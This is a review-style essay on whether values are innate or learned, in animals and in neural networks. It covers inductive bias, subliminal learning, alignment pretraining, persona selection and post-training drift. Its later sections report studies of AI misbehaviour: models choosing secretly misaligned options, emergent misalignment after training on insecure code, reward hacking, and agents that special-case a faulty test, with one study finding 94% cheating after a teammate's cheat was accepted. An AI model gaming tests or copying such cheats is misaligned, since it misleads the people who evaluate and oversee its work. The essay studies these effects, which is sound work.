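Miller is right that any theory of values has to allow for genetic differences, but twin studies cannot show whether those differences lie in stored values, drives or ways of learning. Turner's reply is weak because it is compatible with almost any heritability. Pope has said that shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. A better test would be to take genetic variants linked to a value and trace which cells they affect. The results would support Byrnes and Turner if most of the variants acted on drives in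 the hypothalamus or on learning throughout the cortex, and Miller if most of them built specific circuits in the cortex that responded to moral situations before a child had any experience of them.

### Wiring that is there before experience

Some researchers have looked for such built-in structure in *brain organoids*, clumps of tissue a few millimetres across that scientists grow from stem cells. Organoids have never had a body and receive no signals from the outside world. In 2025 Tal Sharf of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that neurons in human organoids fire in recurring sequences, with some cells reliably active before others. The team found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures of cortical neurons that they had first separated from one another. This suggests that the sequences depend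 on how the tissue builds itself.

Cortical tissue therefore has some organisation before it has any experience, so comparing it to a network with random weights is too simple. But nobody has shown that the sequences represent anything, and an organoid has no behaviour that could reveal a fear or a preference. Byrnes's theory is about whether the cortex produces *useful* signals before it learns, and orderly activity could just as well be a framework for later learning. Byrnes also accepts that genes lay out the large-scale connections of the cortex, and claims only that the fine wiring is random.

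Experiments on animals show how built-in activity and learning can work together. Michael Crair of Yale University and colleagues (2021) studied young mice whose eyes had not yet opened. Waves of activity spread across their retinas in a pattern like the one a mouse sees when it runs forwards. When the researchers disrupted the waves, neurons in a visual area of the midbrain became worse at detecting the direction of movement. Genes had in effect supplied training data that prepared the young brain for seeing.

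The evidence on faces, the standard example of a built-in social interest, is less consistent. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred them at first sight. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not prefer to look at faces and did not develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in them, so those patches evidently needed experience of faces to develop. The result casts some doubt on the innate face detector in Byrnes's account, although newborn babies' interest in faces still supports it.

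## Is an untrained neural network a blank slate?

An untrained artificial neural network has none of the drives that genes give a newborn animal, so it seems closer to a blank slate than any animal. But a network with no built-in tendencies of any kind could not learn anything useful from any amount of data.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a network has to learn when it is wrong for a child to take a toy. It receives three yes-or-no facts: whether another child is using the toy, whether an adult is watching and whether the toy is red. These facts can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. A rule labels each of the eight cases "wrong" or "fine", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

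The training examples cover six of the cases. When an adult is watching, taking a toy that another child is using is wrong and taking an unused toy is fine, whatever its colour. When no adult is watching, taking an unused toy is also fine. The examples leave out the two cases in which another child is using the toy and no adult is watching. Four rules fit everything the network has seen:

| It is wrong to take a toy that another child is using... | Red toy, no adult | Other toy, no adult |
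|---|---|---|
| always | Wrong | Wrong |
| only if an adult is watching | Fine | Fine |
| if an adult is watching or the toy is red | Wrong | Fine |
| if an adult is watching or the toy is not red | Fine | Wrong |

If the four rules are equally likely, any guess about either missing case has a 50% chance of being right, because two of the rules classify that case as wrong and two classify it as fine. So the network has learned nothing about these two cases from the six examples. A seventh example would settle one of them, but a guess about the other would still have a 50% chance of being right.

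The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any bias can only repeat the examples it has seen. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a more general result, one of the *no free lunch* theorems: every learning method does only as well as random guessing on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible rules. A learner can beat chance only if its inductive bias suits the world it is learning about. Carruthers's remark that nobody can learn from nothing how to learn is therefore true of machines too.

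### A preference for simple rules

Most people would choose the first rule in the table. It uses only one of the three facts, while the second uses two and the others use all three. Neural networks tend to favour simple rules too. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. But they had no good way to vary this preference, so they could not show that it was why trained networks do well on new cases.

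Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to vary it. They used small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 cases and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and measured its complexity, K, by how well the string could be compressed. A string of 128 zeros is very simple, for example, while a random-looking one is complex. The probability that random weights produce a particular function f has a ceiling that falls steeply as K rises:

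P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

Here a and b are constants. Complex functions also far outnumber simple ones, since their number grows roughly as 2^K. If a is about 1, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. If someone picked functions at random instead, nearly all would be complex.

In one type of network, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all 64 training cases, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test cases. Networks with a strong bias toward simple functions made far fewer mistakes than networks with a weaker one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

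These networks were tiny compared with a language model, but the experiment is good evidence that a network's built-in bias helps it generalise. The bias works because much of the world is fairly regular, so simple rules are often right.

However, simplicity does not favour good values over bad ones. Suppose that in the toy example an adult was watching whenever, and only when, another child was using the toy. "Don't take a toy that someone is using" and "don't take a toy while an adult is watching" would then fit the examples equally well. Each rule depends on a single fact, so a preference for simple rules would not favour the considerate rule over the sneaky one.

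Developers add other biases through the architecture. Many image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so what they learn about an eye in one corner also helps them recognise an eye in another.

The training signal can also affect how a network generalises. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe experiments on turning statements into questions. To turn "the boy who can swim is happy" into a question, a learner has to move the auxiliary verb "is" to the front, not "can", although "can" comes first. Simpler sentences often fit both the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence, and the rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks learned to move the first auxiliary verb. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with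 a more realistic training signal, and their networks learned the correct rule.

### Languages that no human could speak

If neural networks had no relevant bias, they should learn an absurd language as easily as a real one. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky thinks children are born with a universal grammar that rules out the impossible ones.

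In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training small language models from random weights on altered versions of English. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained five models on each language. In some languages they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or put a verb's ending four words after the verb.

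They measured learning by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing between five equally likely words. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and randomly shuffled English the highest. Reversing sentences or misplacing verb endings raised perplexity much less, but the models still learned to give a verb ending a higher probability when it came straight after the verb.

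Kallini and colleagues think the models are biased towards *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Such a bias would help with real languages, but it is much less specific than a universal grammar.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that the models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The two hardest were hard for uninteresting reasons. One had no word order to learn, and the other had a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, which made it many languages in one. The no free lunch theorems imply that every learner must find some data hard. Bowers and Mitchell also note that language models need vastly more text than children do, which suggests that the models lack whatever helps children learn so quickly.

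Later tests have not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that GPT-2 models had a much lower final loss on natural language (0.83) than on reversed language (1.81). But according to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), researchers who tested more natural languages found that in most cases models could not distinguish them from impossible ones. Another team found that some real languages were harder for models than some impossible versions of other languages.

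Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, argue that the difficulty shrinks as models grow. The table shows how much higher a model's perplexity was on each impossible language than on the matching ordinary one:

| Change to English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed from a random point onwards | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 1.2% |
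| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 17.0% |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | 83.9% | 39.3% |

Size is probably not the main reason for this difference. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion weights, had a gap of only 2.2% for late verb endings, whereas a Llama model twice its size had a gap of 14.5%. The Qwen and Llama models had also learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text before they saw the impossible languages, so their results show what an already trained model can learn, but little about the biases of an untrained one.

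Bowers and Mitchell are right that untrained networks have nothing like a complete human grammar built in. But Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is too strong, since the networks that Kallini and colleagues trained from scratch consistently learned English best.

### Giving a network a better start

Researchers can also deliberately build a bias into a network. McCoy and the psychologist Tom Griffiths (2025) began with a Bayesian model, a statistical learner with explicit assumptions about which language patterns are likely. They used it to generate many small artificial languages and trained a network on them one at a time. After each language, they adjusted the network's *starting* weights so that it would learn the next one from fewer examples. The resulting network could learn new artificial patterns from little data, much as the Bayesian model could. It could also learn parts of English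 grammar from ordinary sentences.

Bowers and Mitchell object that this did not greatly reduce the amount of data the network needed. Still, McCoy and Griffiths showed that starting weights can give a network a tendency to learn certain things, as well as ready-made abilities like those of Shuvaev and colleagues' cheetah network. Developers could in principle use the same method to make some values easier to learn than others, though they would first have to write examples that show those values.

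### How a love of cats can hide in a list of numbers

Starting weights can affect what a network learns in ways that nobody planned. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same procedure:

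1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on a million lists of only numbers, generated by a cat-loving Qwen model. The student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

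Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If teacher and student start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that makes it produce the word "cat" more often can also make it slightly more likely to write certain numbers. When a student with the same accidental links between numbers and animals is trained on those numbers, it also picks up the preference for cats.

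Two later experiments support this explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the effect stronger, presumably because it created more accidental links that they shared. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on random numbers but left selected numbers out of the loss, which was enough to change a model's favourite animal to an elephant. The numbers that worked best differed even between models trained by the same recipe with different random starts or data orders.

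A trait can also pass from one model to another through rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, while a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. The student could still pick up the trait, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

In most of these experiments, "the same starting model" means a model that has already been pretrained, so they cannot show whether the original random weights matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effect of the random weights from that of pretraining, using small models called Pythia. The middle column below gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. The last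 column gives the median increase in probability among those runs, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs above the whole comparison group | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared random start helped transfer in these models, but sharing all of pretraining helped far more. In another model family, OLMo, a shared random start helped no more than shared pretraining text. Some transfer occurred in both families even when the models shared neither.

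Tang and colleagues also tested students taken from different points in pretraining. In one set of tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from lists of numbers. Students taken after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps acquired almost none of the preference from teachers taken much later. A nearly untrained network may not yet have the concept of a bear, which the preference depends on.

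Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained the whole network. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained whole Pythia models.

The effect can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in about 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The original model had named wolves in 9%. A preference that mostly disappears when one sentence of instructions is removed is a behaviour, not a value. But the traits that pass from teacher to student are not always as harmless as a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack during tasks can pass on in the same way, though the result was sensitive to the setup.

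### Can pretraining stand in for evolution?

AI researchers also disagree about whether a network should learn from scratch or start with human text. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to get more reward, wants agents that learn from their own experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models only imitate people by predicting what they would say, and have no goal that would make one answer better than another. In his view, animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, and nobody shows them the correct action at each step.

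Patel replied that people do learn by imitation. He cited Henrich's argument that no one could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but regarded imitation as a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. That view may be reasonable as an account of intelligence in general, but it is less convincing for values, which differ between cultures in ways that trial and error alone would not explain.

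Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, answered Sutton in a later interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Most of that ability comes from evolution. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". They train networks to imitate text from the internet, which also gives the networks a lot of knowledge to start from.

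Patel objected, much as Zador argues, that DNA can hold only compact rules for building a brain that learns, whereas pretraining produces the weights themselves. Karpathy largely agreed, but added that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds general methods for solving problems and learning from the prompt. He would like to keep the methods and remove much of the knowledge.

One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 190 times the 750 megabytes that the human genome can hold. Developers can copy all of those weights exactly into the next system, while each child's brain has to grow and learn again. Sutton sees the same advantage for his agents, since developers could copy the network of one that had learned about the world as a starting point for others.

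Evolution and pretraining also select for different things. Natural selection favoured zebras that survived and reproduced, so a foal is born with a motive to stay near its mother as well as the ability to run. Pretraining favours weights that predict text, and it does not give the network a lasting source of reward like an animal's hunger or fear.

Pretraining data comes from people who already have values, so pretraining is more like growing up in a culture than like evolution. Karpathy's comparison works best for a team that starts with a pretrained model.

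Sutton also said that nothing in *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting weights to lower the loss, makes a network generalise well. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that much of a network's ability to generalise may come from its architecture and the range of its starting weights, which favour simple functions before gradient descent begins. But Sutton is right that this does not guarantee the kind of generalisation people want, as the toy example showed.

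### Why these biases are not yet values

Before training, a language model spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens. Pythia models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an untrained one has a loss of about ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8 on any text, whether the text praises kindness or cruelty. It would print nonsense if asked whether to help someone. A particular random initialisation may make some token very slightly more likely, but nobody has shown that an untrained network consistently favours any outcome across different situations, which it would have to do to have a value.

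Designers give an agent of the kind Sutton wants a reward from the start, but that reward is a training signal, and an untrained agent does nothing yet to pursue it. A newborn rat, by contrast, already has reflexes and innate drives. Claim (a), that learners start without values, therefore fits an untrained network better than it fits any newborn animal. The network's biases concern the form of what it learns, such as how simple a rule is or how far apart related words can be. These biases can still influence its later values, because when the training data fit both an honest and a dishonest rule, they help determine which one the network learns.

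## Where do a language model's values come from?

An untrained network has biases but no values, so a language model must get its values during training or from what it reads afterwards. Training has up to three stages: pretraining, *midtraining* (a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected data) and post-training. The finished model also responds to its *context*, meaning the instructions, messages and files it is given. Researchers can change the data at one stage, keep the rest the same and see how the model's behaviour changes.

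### Reading about good and bad AI

A lot of writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, warned in 2025 that models trained on such writing might learn to behave the same way. He called this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its developers intend.

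To test this idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained networks with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. The networks had the same architecture, learning rule and training signal, and only the text about AI differed. One network received ordinary web text. For another, the team removed the roughly 9% of documents that were about AI or hostile non-human minds. For the rest, they added documents in which an AI system has a tempting chance to, for example, deceive people or gain power, and either takes it or turns it down. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories, which made up about 1% of the training text.

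The team then told each network that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the networks chose the misaligned option. The added documents matched the situations in the main questions but not those in the "new" questions. The post-trained networks also had a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

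| Text about AI | Main questions | New questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad conduct that a pretrained model tends towards when it plays a given character. Adding documents about good AI changed this prior far more than removing text about AI did. The added documents worked just as well on new questions, so the models had not simply memorised the right answers.

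The 45% for ordinary text is harder to interpret. Choosing at random would give a score of about 50%, and the network trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position in the list. Its score may therefore reflect poor understanding rather than a tendency to misbehave. For the same reason, the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm, especially since the score did not rise on the new questions. The 67% for bad examples in midtraining is much better evidence because it is well above chance.

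The network trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining was also better than the ordinary one after post-training, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad conduct may make such conduct easier to target in post-training. They did not test this explanation, which would also need to explain why bad examples in midtraining had the opposite effect.

The remaining gap of 34% against 9% may be partly due to weak post-training, because the safety examples were mostly about users who ask for harmful help, not AI systems that seek power. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time with the same system prompt. A model can therefore get a low score without added documents about good AI.

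Each network cost about $35,000 to train, so the team trained only one of each kind and could not measure how much the random starting weights matter. But they trained six networks on text that included documents about good AI, adding the documents at different stages and to filtered or unfiltered text, and all six scored below 10% before post-training. Chance is very unlikely to explain this. Changing the data can therefore change which option a network picks, even when its structure and training signal stay the same.

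It is less clear that the networks acquired values. They were too small to carry out long tasks, so nobody could check whether their actions would match their answers. The added documents made little difference to their scores on the Big Five personality traits, which suggests that the effect was narrow. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas.

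### Does it matter when the values arrive?

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about good AI worked well even when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The final score was 9%, the same as when they were added throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a case in which timing mattered much more. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant to follow, and had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each one by the constitution. They trained some networks on the comments throughout pretraining, some on the same comments only in midtraining, and some without the comments. All the networks then went through the same post-training, which also expressed the constitution's values.

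The researchers tested the networks on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers that somebody has faked trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The researchers used many such choices to work out how each network ranked 16 values. Networks trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The others, including those trained on the comments in midtraining, ranked learning and creativity highest.

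The early networks also chose risky options less often. Their lead over the late networks was about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of text, and 19 points with 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. The researchers changed both network size and the amount of text, so we can't tell which increased the lead. Two sizes are also too few to predict the result for a much larger model.

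These results bear more directly on values than those of Tice and colleagues, because they concern priorities across many unfamiliar situations. This difference may also explain why the two teams disagree about timing. Late training might be enough for a network to learn what a good AI does in a familiar kind of dilemma, but the network might need much longer to learn an order of priorities that it can apply elsewhere. Late comments did, however, protect the networks against *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) at least as well as early comments did.

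Values that a model learns late can also fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach compassion for animals to the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1. They chose this value partly because ordinary post-training does little to address it. They trained one copy on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals without saying that anyone ought to care, and another on a similar number of sample conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. On a 26-question test, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%.

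Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both were about 52%.

The comparison between documents and conversations isn't fair. The documents were much longer, and the training program calculated the loss on every token in them but only on the assistant's answers in the conversations. The copy trained on documents therefore learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Differences in the amount of data, its form or the training signal could each explain the higher score.

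The authors suspect that the effect faded because they gave the documents to a model that had already been through post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues gave theirs to a pretrained one. But in a separate comparison, a model that had read about animals also became more compassionate towards *people* than one that had read about urban planning, and it remained so after further training. That suggests it had learned something more general than a rule about animals, although the test of compassion for people had only 15 questions.

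### Choosing one character from many

Documents about AI might affect a model by describing the kind of character it is supposed to play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict how a novel or an argument on a web forum will continue, a model has to predict what different people would say, so pretraining teaches it to portray a huge number of characters, or *personas*. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, most of the assistant's traits come from characters the model learned in pretraining.

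Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's response with a sentence about keeping its secret goal hidden, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged it. Another Claude model, running a small vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

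Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a language model that control traits such as flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such patterns form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use the early versions to strengthen or weaken a trait in the post-trained model. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up some of the characters' traits.

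But knowing about a trait is different from having it. A person has to understand cruelty to reject it, and a network could learn to represent cruelty in pretraining but learn only in post-training whether the assistant should be cruel. The early patterns show that pretraining supplies the concepts, but not that it determines the assistant's priorities.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training adds preferences that affect even text the assistant is not supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would get a probability problem, a kind of task it prefers. If it landed tails, Claude would have to help poison a city's water. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of this test, Claude tended to favour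 whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained network Anthropic had made it from mostly gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The persona selection model is also hard to disprove, because Marks and colleagues explain behaviour that no human character would show, such as a model contradicting itself about 3 + 5, as a failed attempt to portray the assistant. They say they don't know how complete the account is, but they give a reason to expect it to be largely right. A network probably has an inductive bias towards reusing abilities it already has. If so, built-in structure also helps to determine where the assistant's values come from.

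### When post-training changes a model's views

Post-training usually begins with example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then uses judgements about which of two answers is better (*preference training*). In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's opinions change during this process. They started with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

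Most of the change in the models' answers came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the data. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it made a small Llama model's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a dataset of mostly supportive answers, made the same model 15 points more likely to support immigration. Both datasets were designed to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

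Preference training with two popular datasets usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, although one method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely. They found that the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mainly in style, so a model can learn little about opinions from them.

The researchers then wrote their own pairs of answers, one for and one against each position, and trained the small Llama model to prefer the answers in favour. They used three common methods of preference training on the same pairs. Support for immigration rose by 53 points with a method called DPO, by 15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. PPO tries to maximise:

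reward − β × distance from the model's earlier answers

The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier answers. When the researchers lowered β, the model's opinions could change more.

This experiment separates the effect of the training signal from that of the data unusually well, because the model and the pairs of answers were the same each time. The change in opinion still ranged from zero to 53 points. But Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so they can't say how much it contributes. They also define a value as a model's average position on a topic, which doesn't show why the model takes that position. A model could support immigration because it cares about refugees, cares about economic growth, or tends to agree with whatever a question mentions.

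### Why later training can be easy to undo

If post-training adds only a thin layer to what a model learned before, a little more training might remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their mathematical model treats training as a way of compressing data. It predicts that when further training disturbs a network, each earlier dataset suffers in inverse proportion to its size:

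size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the network's fit to the post-training data should get worse 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models and saved copies along the way. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier copy produced a lower loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

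In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety scores fell faster during the unsafe training. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second experiment doesn't show that the models were returning to pretraining, because the researchers trained them directly on unsafe answers. A model that starts with a higher safety score can also lose more points. The experiment in which compassion for animals faded is a fairer test, since the later conversations had nothing to do with animals. But that model had only just learned compassion, from a small amount of data, and a network might forget anything it learned recently without being drawn back to pretraining. Ji and colleagues also tested only models with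 up to 13 billion weights, and did not follow any model through all of pretraining and post-training.

### How one bad habit can spread

Post-training can also change a model's behavior far beyond the apparent subject of the training data. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple requests with computer code that had security holes. The model then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although its new training data contained nothing about either. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

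The persona selection model explains it as an inference about character. Suppose a network treats the assistant as 99 times as likely to be well-meaning as malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would leave a hidden security hole in half of all answers, and a well-meaning one in only 0.5%. Each example of insecure code is then 100 times as likely to come from the malicious character:

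| Insecure examples | Odds, malicious to well-meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 |
| 1 | 100 to 99 |
| 2 | 10,000 to 99 |

After two examples, the malicious character is about 100 times as likely, and the network will portray it in other conversations too. The numbers are invented, and real training changes a network much more gradually, but the illustration shows how a narrow habit could affect the rest of the network's behavior.

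If this explanation is right, training a model on insecure code should do less harm when the user *asks* for the code, because a well-meaning assistant would write it too and the code is no longer evidence of bad character. Researchers have confirmed this. Models trained on the same code with such requests added, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, did not become broadly misaligned. The answers and the training signal were the same with and without the requests, so the difference must come from how the network interprets an answer in light of the request, which it learned to do largely in pretraining.

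Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger when the model became misaligned. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

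Emergent misalignment can also begin with *reward hacking*, getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Anthropic's researchers suggested that pretraining had taught the models to associate cheating with misalignment. Telling a model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable broke the association. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objects that this fix depends on the wording of a prompt and so does not solve the problem.

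Tice and colleagues tested whether a better alignment prior would protect a model from emergent misalignment, and found that their documents about good AI did not prevent it. A persona also does not explain every trait that spreads in unexpected ways. Subliminal learning, for example, can work through lists of numbers that do not describe anyone's character.

### When the other agents cheat

A model's behaviour can change a great deal even when its weights do not. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents had instructions not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected answer. They could instead submit an honest program that failed that test, or report the problem.

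In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Among agents that worked alone and saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after being told in one sentence that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat. But many agents copied cheats that they knew the system had rejected, so they probably also learned how to cheat from the record.

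In real groups of agents, it is hard to tell whether the others influenced an agent or it was already inclined to act as it did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used a message board to share ways of cheating, but they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding what each agent would see. No training took place, so the differences in the results came from the context alone, not from a change in the training signal or the weights.

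GPT-5.6 Luna's honesty in these tasks didn't last when the situation changed, so by that test it was a behaviour and not a value. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but the experiments can't show which stage of training was responsible. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

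The effect of seeing an accepted cheat could last beyond the problem in which it appeared. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

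## Can an AI system acquire aims that its training data never showed it?

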